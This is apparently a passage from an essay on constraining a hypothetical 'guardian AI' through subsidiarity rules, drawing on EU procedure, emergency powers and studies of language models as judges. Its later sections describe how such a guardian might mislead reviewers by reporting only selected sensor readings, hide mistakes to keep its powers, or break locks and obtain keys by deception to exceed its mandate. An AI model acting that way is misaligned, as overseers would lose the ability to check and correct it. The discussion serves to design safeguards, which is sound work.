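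The communities have already decided that a laboratory may have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing an infection outside its own town. The guardian may go further only if it is more likely than not that a laboratory exceeds this limit. A machine could estimate how much research, including research on vaccines, would be lost under stricter limits, but it could not determine how much risk the communities should accept in exchange for a vaccine.

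Next, the guardian estimates what the communities can do. With its one part-time inspector, the upper town can hold the risk to about 1 in 1,000. A joint inspectorate with the neighbouring towns would reduce it to 1 in 4,000. If the guardian also paid for a second set of air filters and trained the inspectors, the risk would fall to 1 in 12,000. That meets the standard, so the guardian must offer that help and stop there. It may not take over the laboratory, even if doing so would cut the risk to 1 in 50,000.

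These estimates are very hard to make. If a laboratory has operated for 20 years without an escape, that record alone shows with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 1 in 7. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take roughly 30,000 years of operation without an escape, added up across similar laboratories. The guardian would have to rely on near misses, equipment tests and a model of how accidents happen. A more capable system might build a better model, but there would be too few actual escapes for the communities to check it against. The communities should at least require a range instead of a single figure.

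Now suppose the university refuses to admit the inspectors because a sponsor wants secrecy, and the council doesn't insist because the laboratory provides jobs. This case has all the warning signs in the economists' test: the neighbours can't see inside, the upper town gains by carrying on, and nobody can punish it. Because the available help is useless, the risk stays at about 1 in 1,000, and the guardian may go on to the comparison.

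The guardian has a legitimate reason to act, because the virus would cross boundaries. But the comparison has to include the guardian's own failures. A hurried shutdown could itself cause an accident, and if the guardian imposed one safety procedure on every laboratory, a mistake in it would affect them all at once. Self-rule should get fairly little weight here, since most of the people at risk live outside the town and have no say in its government.

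The guardian could publish its findings, order the university to admit the joint inspectors, suspend work on the airborne strain, or close the laboratory. Publication would achieve little because the council already knows. Admitting the inspectors, together with the filters, lowers the risk to 1 in 12,000, so the guardian must choose inspection over closure, even though closure would be safer. This assumes that the communities consider compulsory inspection less intrusive than a ban on one strain. Researchers who value their privacy might disagree, so people should rank the measures by intrusiveness in advance.

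The order ends after a year, or earlier if the university reaches its own agreement with the inspectors. To renew it, the guardian must estimate again what the communities could do on their own. A year without an accident is weak evidence either way, because the order may have worked or may never have been necessary. The charter should specify who gets the benefit of the doubt. Giving it to the town would let unnecessary orders lapse, but would occasionally end one that was preventing an escape.

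### How many interventions would be mistaken?

A guardian that judges 90% of matters correctly could still be wrong most of the times it intervenes. Suppose it examines 1,000 matters, and in 50 of them the community cannot meet the standard. If it detects 90% of these, it intervenes rightly in 45 and misses five. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, it intervenes in another 95. It has then judged 900 of the 1,000 matters correctly, but 95 of its 140 interventions, or 68%, are mistaken.

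The mistakes are so numerous because most communities are coping, and a small share of a large group can outnumber a large share of a small one. The false-alarm rate therefore matters more than the detection rate:

| False-alarm rate | Correct interventions | Mistaken interventions | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 95 | 68% |
| 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 17% |
| 0.25% | 45 | 2.4 | 5% |

The share of interventions that are mistaken also rises as communities improve. If the guardian's help left only ten real incapacities in every 1,000 matters, a system with a 1% false-alarm rate would make nine correct interventions and about ten mistaken ones. A guardian that was good at helping would therefore have to become more accurate to keep that share from rising.

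One remedy is to let the guardian examine only matters that a community or a resident has referred to it, much as the Synod of Emden did with disputes between congregations. If 30% of referred matters were real incapacities, even a system with a 10% false-alarm rate would be wrong in only about 21% of its interventions. However, some people with a good complaint would never make it, perhaps because they fear the council.

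Another remedy is a second opinion. If an independent reviewer with the same error rates checked the 140 interventions, it would approve about 40 of the 45 correct ones and only about ten of the 95 mistaken ones, reducing the share of mistakes among approved interventions to 19%. This works only if the reviewer makes different mistakes, and a second copy of the same model would probably be wrong about many of the same towns.

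How many mistakes are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind does. If failing to act would be M times as bad as acting wrongly, the guardian does the least harm on average by acting whenever the probability of a real incapacity is above 1/(1 + M). When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing an unsafe laboratory is 99 times as bad as inspecting a safe one, the threshold is 1%, and the guardian would order many unnecessary inspections. A threshold that low may be sensible for inspections, but it would be intolerable for closures, which do far more damage when they are wrong. The communities have to choose M for each type of order, and for the laboratory they may want a lower threshold than "more likely than not".

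The communities would also have trouble finding out the guardian's real error rate. Once the guardian has taken over a river, nobody can observe whether the water board would have coped, so a false alarm looks just like a success. The charter could require the guardian to stand back from a random sample of the minor cases it flags and record what happens, but it should not extend this to serious cases like the laboratory.

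### Language models as judges

Several recent experiments have tested language models on legal judgement, but none of those described here tested subsidiarity. They show roughly how such systems can fail, but not whether a guardian's false-alarm rate would be closer to 10% or 1%.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to repeat an experiment that other researchers had carried out with 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o was influenced by precedent and not by sympathy, as students had been in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried different prompts to make it behave more like the judges, without success.

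This is somewhat encouraging for a guardian, because a charter's drafters would want much the same thing: a system that follows the written rule and isn't swayed by a moving story. But GPT-4o had a precedent to follow, whereas a new guardian would have no rulings on what "sufficiently" means. Sympathy can also draw attention to something important, such as the residents of a district that the council has left without clean water. Posner and Saran argued in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) that AI should support human judges, not try to reproduce them. In April 2026 Posner still thought AI was unlikely to replace judges soon, according to UChicago Law's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*.

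A machine's verdict may also depend on which side argues better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tests this on 15 appeals that had divided the human judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Some models wrote arguments of varying quality for each side, and other models acted as judges. The researchers varied which side had the better advocate to measure how far the verdict followed the advocate instead of the facts and the law. They also changed the order of the arguments and compared the models' reactions with human experts' assessments.

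Suttle and Lillis point out that a good judge must be open to persuasion but must not simply agree with the most skilful speaker. This matters for the laboratory, where the university can afford excellent lawyers and the lower town may have none. It matters even more if the guardian writes the case for its own intervention and then judges it. Suttle and Lillis cite findings by Zhao and colleagues that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade, but that models are easier to persuade on subjective questions than on objective ones. Whether a town is doing well enough is partly a subjective question.

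The American cases came from a collection by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who found that leading models from 2024 sometimes chose a different winner when given exactly the same question again, even with randomness set as low as possible. Coan and Surden (2025) found that when language models were used to interpret constitutions, their answers were sensitive to the wording of the prompt and to counterarguments. A charter could partly address this problem by requiring the guardian to judge each matter many times, with the question worded differently, and to treat a divided result as a doubt in the community's favour, although this would not catch a mistake that the system made every time.

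Models also struggle to apply the law in writing. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested them on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the knowledge test, but none passed the practical written part. They cited the wrong provisions, invented material and argued poorly. The researchers also had models mark the answers, and the marks often differed from those of the official examiners, which is a bad sign for any charter that relies on one model to check another.

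*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. It responds to lawyers and judges who want models to settle the meaning of words in contracts and statutes, or even to decide whole cases. The conclusion seems right for now, but some of the evidence is dated, and newer models may well cite the correct provisions and give steadier answers. Better models would not remove the difference between GPT-4o and the federal judges, because they disagreed about what should influence a verdict.

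### Missing ability and missing agreement

A model might do badly on a test of subsidiarity because it is poor at estimating what towns can do, or because the people marking it disagree about what counts as enough. Better training could fix the first problem but not the second.

Suppose people from ten communities read the same 200 past cases and agree about only 120 of them. The other 80 have no correct answer, so any answer the model gives will match some readers' judgments and contradict others'. The error rates above have the same limitation because they are based on an assumed count of exactly 50 real incapacities in 1,000 matters, which makes sense only after the communities have agreed on a standard.

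Some EU disputes are probably of this kind. The Commission and the Riksdag could both accept the 75% figure and still disagree about whether the states needed a common rule. More data on shipping might narrow the disagreement but would not necessarily end it.

Lawyers know this difficulty from the "reasonable person", whose imagined conduct they use to judge whether someone was careless. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (2025), a study of whether AI can predict how ordinary people judge reasonableness, cites Kevin Tobia's view that the idea is "partly statistical and partly prescriptive". "Sufficiently" seems to be similar. A machine can calculate how clean most towns keep their rivers, but matching the average is not good enough if most towns poison the water, and a town with safe water has not failed just because most others have better water.

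A charter can resolve some of this by replacing the word with a number, as the communities did for the laboratory. Researchers can then at least begin to test how well a machine estimates the risk. Other questions are hard to settle with a number. Few people, for example, would accept a formula for how much control over its schools a town may lose in return for better exam results. On such questions the guardian should supply the facts and leave the decision to a vote. Coan and Surden warn that people who use a model can easily miss the judgements built into it, so the guardian should also have to state each standard it applied and who chose it.

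A machine could still show communities that disagree about a standard when their disagreement affects the result. With help, the laboratory's risk is 1 in 12,000. If some communities want a limit of 1 in 5,000 and others want 1 in 10,000, the laboratory passes either way, and they can decide the case without agreeing on a limit. If others want 1 in 20,000, the laboratory fails that limit, so the result depends on which limit the communities adopt, and the guardian has to wait for them to choose.

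## Who could overrule the guardian, and would they be able to?

A guardian that applies the subsidiarity test itself will sometimes get it wrong, so somebody else must be able to overrule it. Reformers in the EU have proposed vetoes, a special court and longer deadlines, with almost no success. For a guardian AI, emergency orders that expire automatically look better than a veto, because communities get their powers back without having to act. But the people who review those orders will need evidence that does not come from the guardian, and a way to stop it if it ignores their ruling.

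### The repairs proposed for the EU

A yellow card only obliges the Commission to reconsider its proposal, so an obvious fix is a "red card" that blocks it. The Lisbon Treaty did not include one, and Schütze's *Subsidiarity after Lisbon* (2009) welcomed the omission. Schütze cites other lawyers who thought that a veto for national parliaments would compromise the Commission's independence and give the states too much control. He adds that policy stalls more easily when more bodies have to agree to a law, and that national parliaments do more good by controlling their own ministers.

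EU leaders offered a red card in February 2016, in a settlement meant to persuade British voters to stay in the EU. If national parliaments with more than 55% of the votes, then at least 31 of 56, objected within twelve weeks, the Council would drop the proposal unless it could amend the text to meet their concerns. No proposal has drawn more than 22 votes, so the red card would not have stopped any of the three proposals that received a yellow card. The settlement lapsed when Britain voted to leave.

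Other reformers preferred judges. Schütze describes a 1990 proposal to let the Court of Justice check a bill for subsidiarity before it took effect, as the Court could already do with international agreements. The legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who co-wrote that proposal, later suggested a new court only for disputes about competence and subsidiarity, with members from the states' constitutional courts. The convention on the Constitutional Treaty rejected both ideas because it wanted the monitoring of bills to stay political. That objection has little force against a court for a guardian AI, because the AI's orders would not go through a parliament.

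More recent requests are modest. In October 2024 COSAC, the conference of parliamentary EU committees, asked that parliaments get ten weeks instead of eight to object to a proposal, and that one quarter of the "votes cast" be enough for a yellow card. It presumably meant one quarter of the votes allocated to parliaments, since only parliaments that object cast votes. That would be 14 of 54 votes, and no proposal in 2024 drew more than six.

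In November 2025, the European Parliament welcomed COSAC's request and called for twelve weeks at the next treaty revision. It also wanted a "green card" to give national parliaments a more positive role. It had proposed both ideas two years earlier in its treaty amendments, with the green card as a way for national and regional parliaments to propose laws (European Parliament, 2024). Those amendments would also have strengthened the Court's review of subsidiarity.

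The European Commission replied to COSAC that a longer deadline and a lower threshold "would require Treaty change", and that more dialogue and meetings could help sooner. It gave the European Parliament much the same answer, adding that a stronger role for national parliaments should not make lawmaking slower or more complicated. Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that the Commission also thinks the threshold should stay where it is.

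The Commission is right that only a treaty change could oblige it to review a proposal at 14 votes, but it could promise to do so voluntarily. It already goes beyond the protocol by leaving August and Christmas out of the eight weeks and sending a joint reply at seven votes. Communities under a guardian should not depend on such promises. They should write their powers to overrule the guardian into the charter at the start, because later amendments may need the consent of communities that prefer the existing rules.

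### Who may object, and what an objection does

In 2006, Ritzer, Ruttloff and Linhart foresaw some of the early-warning procedure's problems in *How to Sharpen a Dull Sword*. They expected that a governing majority in parliament would rarely oppose a European law that its own government had endorsed. They also pointed out that national politicians may prefer the EU to pass necessary but unpopular laws so that they can blame it.

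A town council could use a guardian AI in the same way. If the tannery has to shut a production line, councillors who need its workers' votes may be glad to let the guardian give the order, even though the council could have given it. The right to object should therefore extend beyond the council's majority to a quarter of the councillors, local associations and any resident whom the order affects.

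The number of objections needed is a separate problem. Ritzer and colleagues warned that a quorum would become harder to reach as the EU grew. In a federation of 200 towns, the EU's one-third rule would require 67 to object, even if the river ran through only two. An objection from one affected town should be enough to start a review but not to stop the guardian, because otherwise the upper town would veto every limit on its own tannery.

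The charter must also say whether the guardian has to wait for objections before acting. EU legislators normally can't reach agreement on a draft during the eight weeks in which national parliaments can object, except in urgent cases. A similar pause would suit a new discharge limit, which can wait while the towns take their own measurements. If someone objects to an order already in force, the reviewers should decide within a day or so whether to suspend it until they rule.

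### The burden of proof, the judges and the penalty

Schütze looks to American law for ways to put the burden on the higher authority. The US Supreme Court expects Congress to say clearly when it means to displace state law, and the Court presumes in some traditional areas of state power that Congress did not mean to. These rules help the states only when a federal law is ambiguous. A guardian AI could easily write unambiguous orders, so it should have to provide evidence instead.

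Schütze wants the Court of Justice to abandon manifest-error review for subsidiarity and annul laws that restrict national autonomy disproportionately. He accepts that this would draw judges into fundamental political questions, but thinks constitutional courts exist to decide them. A charter could give its judges a slightly less demanding task. The guardian would have to produce the facts it relied on, as the Court of Justice required of legislators in the Mobility Package case, and the judges would lift its order if an important fact was missing.

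Weiler's idea for staffing a special court would work well for one that can overrule a guardian. Judges from towns outside the dispute could hear the case, advised by their own engineers. The guardian should have no say in their appointment or budget. Germany's constitutional court is not a specialist court, yet it has enforced a necessity test, so independence and clear instructions probably matter more than specialisation.

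When the Court of Justice annuls a law, the legislators can try again. Annulment alone would be too mild for a guardian. If the guardian wrongly closes the tannery for a month, reopening it does not bring back the customers. The tannery should receive compensation, but this would not deter the guardian, because the communities would probably have to fund it and a machine has no salary to lose. A better deterrent is to take away the power that the guardian misused. For example, after two unlawful orders about water in one year, it could only give advice about water until the communities voted to restore the power. The communities would then not have to choose between tolerating the guardian's mistakes and shutting down the whole system.

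The penalty might make a guardian that wanted to keep its powers hesitate in a real emergency or try to hide a mistake. The judges should therefore count only orders that were unjustified on the evidence available at the time, and punish concealment more heavily than error.

### A leak at two in the morning

Suppose the guardian detects poison leaking from a storage tank at the tannery at two in the morning. The poison will reach the lower town's water intake at eight. The upper town's duty engineer is not answering the phone, and the water board has no night staff. The charter covers pollution that crosses a boundary, and the guardian can shut the tannery's valves remotely.

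If the towns have a prior veto, the guardian must notify them and wait. A 24-hour wait is far shorter than the EU's eight weeks, but people would be drinking the poison long before the 24 hours were up. The towns could cut the wait to one hour, but nobody would read the notice at that time of night, so they would have no real chance to use their veto.

The alternative is to let the guardian act at once under an order that expires after three days. The table compares the two rules over 100 such alarms, using invented figures. Thirty of the alarms are real, and waiting a day to respond to one leads to two more deaths on average. The other 70 are false. The first row shows the veto at its best, with the towns stopping every false alarm and letting every real one through.

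| Rule | Lives lost by waiting | Days of needless closure |
|---|---|---|
| The towns have 24 hours to veto | 60 | 0 |
| The guardian acts, and the order expires after three days | 0 | 210 |
| The guardian acts and can renew its own orders, which last 30 days on average | 0 | 2,100 |

Automatic expiry causes 3.5 days of needless closure for each life it saves, which most people would accept. If only five of the 100 alarms were real, that would rise to 28.5 days. The communities should therefore record how many alarms turn out to be real, and take away the guardian's power to act first if the share falls too low.

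An order that expires also needs somebody's active support to continue, so it ends if the communities do nothing. In the EU, by contrast, a parliament that stays silent helps the Commission's proposal through, and most parliaments stay silent most of the time. But the tank may take ten days to repair, and the upper town might gladly let the order lapse before then so that the tannery could reopen. The power to renew should therefore belong to the joint water board or the court, and never to the guardian.

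### Emergencies that do not end

Rost describes an early version of such a limit in ancient Rome, where the Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. Rost argues that the limit worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than everyone else, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. A guardian AI might meet none of these conditions, so its orders need to expire even if it doesn't cooperate.

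A time limit is also weak if renewal is easy. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Its parliament extended the emergency six times, so it lasted almost two years, and moved some of the powers into ordinary law before it ended. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder by requiring 60% of the National Assembly to approve every extension after the first. A charter could similarly raise the required majority each time the communities renewed an order.

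The guardian might also call ordinary problems emergencies. Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt certain crisis measures without the European Parliament, and the early-warning procedure does not apply to them. The Commission says the article has helped the EU respond quickly to recent crises, but the European Parliament objected in 2025 when the Commission relied on it for an €800 billion rearmament plan. Ritzer and colleagues had seen a similar danger in a rule that lets the Commission skip consultations in exceptionally urgent cases. If the Commission regularly claimed urgency, the duty to consult would mean very little, so they wanted judges to give the Commission little discretion over what counts as urgent.

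Urgency can also delay the evidence. When the Commission has no time for an impact assessment, it may publish its analysis up to three months after the proposal, by which time the parliaments' eight weeks could be over. A guardian would not need this delay, since it could publish its readings at the moment it closed the valves.

An expiry date on the guardian's orders does not protect against acts that cannot be undone. Suppose the guardian could dilute the poison only by emptying a reservoir across twenty farms. The order would be carried out within the hour, so its expiry after three days would not save the crops. The towns should decide on such acts beforehand, in a plan that names the farms and sets the compensation, and the guardian should be allowed to take them only as the plan provides.

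### Why the checks may fail together

All these safeguards assume that the reviewers can tell a good order from a bad one. Rost argues that three requirements that people usually treat as separate depend on this assumption. The first is legitimacy, which for the philosopher John Rawls depends on citizens being able to follow the reasons for the power used over them. The second is accountability, which needs an overseer who can judge the guardian's performance. The third is freedom from domination, which the philosopher Philip Pettit says people lack if they cannot effectively contest a ruler's decisions, however kind the ruler is. Rost concludes that all three fail together if nobody can assess the guardian.

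Central banks show how separate checks normally keep working when one of them is weak. A bank that explains its reasoning poorly may still have to testify before legislators, whose economists can see whether inflation is on target. Politicians can also replace the bank's leaders.

Suppose the guardian issues 1,000 unlawful orders, and an auditor, a council and a court each miss one in five. If their mistakes are independent, about eight orders will get past all three. If they all rely on the same report from the guardian, they may all miss the same 200.

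Rost distinguishes reasoning that people are not allowed to see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, although its developer kept the method secret. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, so disclosing the method would have solved that problem, but disclosure would not help with a guardian whose reasoning people could not understand. Rost expects that such a guardian would lose much of its advantage if it could use only arguments people could follow.

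Critics could say that Rost's framework was bound to produce this result, because Rost applies democratic tests to an agent defined as exceeding human understanding. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, since they give mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that human institutions can pass some of the tests, but they leave open whether a superintelligent one ever could.

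The argument also works better for some tasks than for others, because people can often check an answer they could never have found. A chemist can test whether the water at the intake is safe without understanding how the guardian predicted the leak. Rost partly accepts this and suggests confining such a system to areas where people can judge it by results, but warns that a very capable agent could learn to influence the measures they use. Subsidiarity is hard to judge by results, because it depends on whether the water board would have coped without the guardian, which a chemist cannot test.

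### Can reviewers enforce a limit they cannot assess?

Rost hopes that independent reviewers could enforce the limits on a mandate, and this hope is justified for some limits. A judge can find out whether an order lasted more than three days, or whether the guardian touched the sewers when its charter covers only the river, without knowing why the guardian acted. The insufficiency condition is harder to enforce because the judge has to estimate what the water board could have done, and most of the evidence may come from the guardian.

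That evidence could mislead the judge even if the guardian reported every figure accurately. Suppose 40 sensors line the river, and each has a 5% chance of giving a falsely high reading on any night. The chance that at least one of them does is 87%. A guardian that wanted to intervene could report the high reading and leave out the normal ones. A judge who received all 40 readings would see the problem immediately.

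The sensors should therefore send their data to the court and the guardian at the same time, and the towns should own some of them. This costs money, and a council looking for savings would be tempted to remove its sensors if their readings had matched the guardian's for ten years. The court may also need an AI system to read so much data. A system from another developer would be safer than a copy of the guardian, which would share its mistakes, but the judges would have to trust a second AI system that they could not fully assess.

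A judge who could not check the guardian's reasoning might also accept a weak case because it was well argued. To reduce this risk, the court should hear the guardian only in writing and give the towns an advocate who can answer each claim.

Even a correct ruling is useless if the guardian can ignore it. The communities could refuse to install a system that exceeded its mandate in tests, but switching off a guardian would be much harder for towns that already relied on it for their water.

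Rost sees three ways in which a system more capable than its overseers might accept correction. It might truly want to, but ensuring that is the unsolved problem of alignment. Its design might make evasion impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable. Or it might lack the ability to evade its overseers, which contradicts the assumption that it is more capable than they are. Rost adds that it might decide for itself that keeping people's trust was worthwhile. A charter can guarantee none of these, so better institutions can only partly solve the problem of enforcing the mandate.

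The towns could at least avoid relying on the guardian's obedience alone. They could fit the tannery's valves with locks that need a digital key, issued by the towns' own equipment and valid for three days. The guardian would then have to break a lock or obtain a key by deception to exceed its mandate. Judges could recognise a broken lock as a breach without understanding the guardian's reasons, unless the guardian had hidden the evidence.

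The locks would help only if the towns could operate the valves themselves. If their last water engineer had retired years ago, they might have to keep renewing the guardian's key even after the court had found the guardian's order unlawful.
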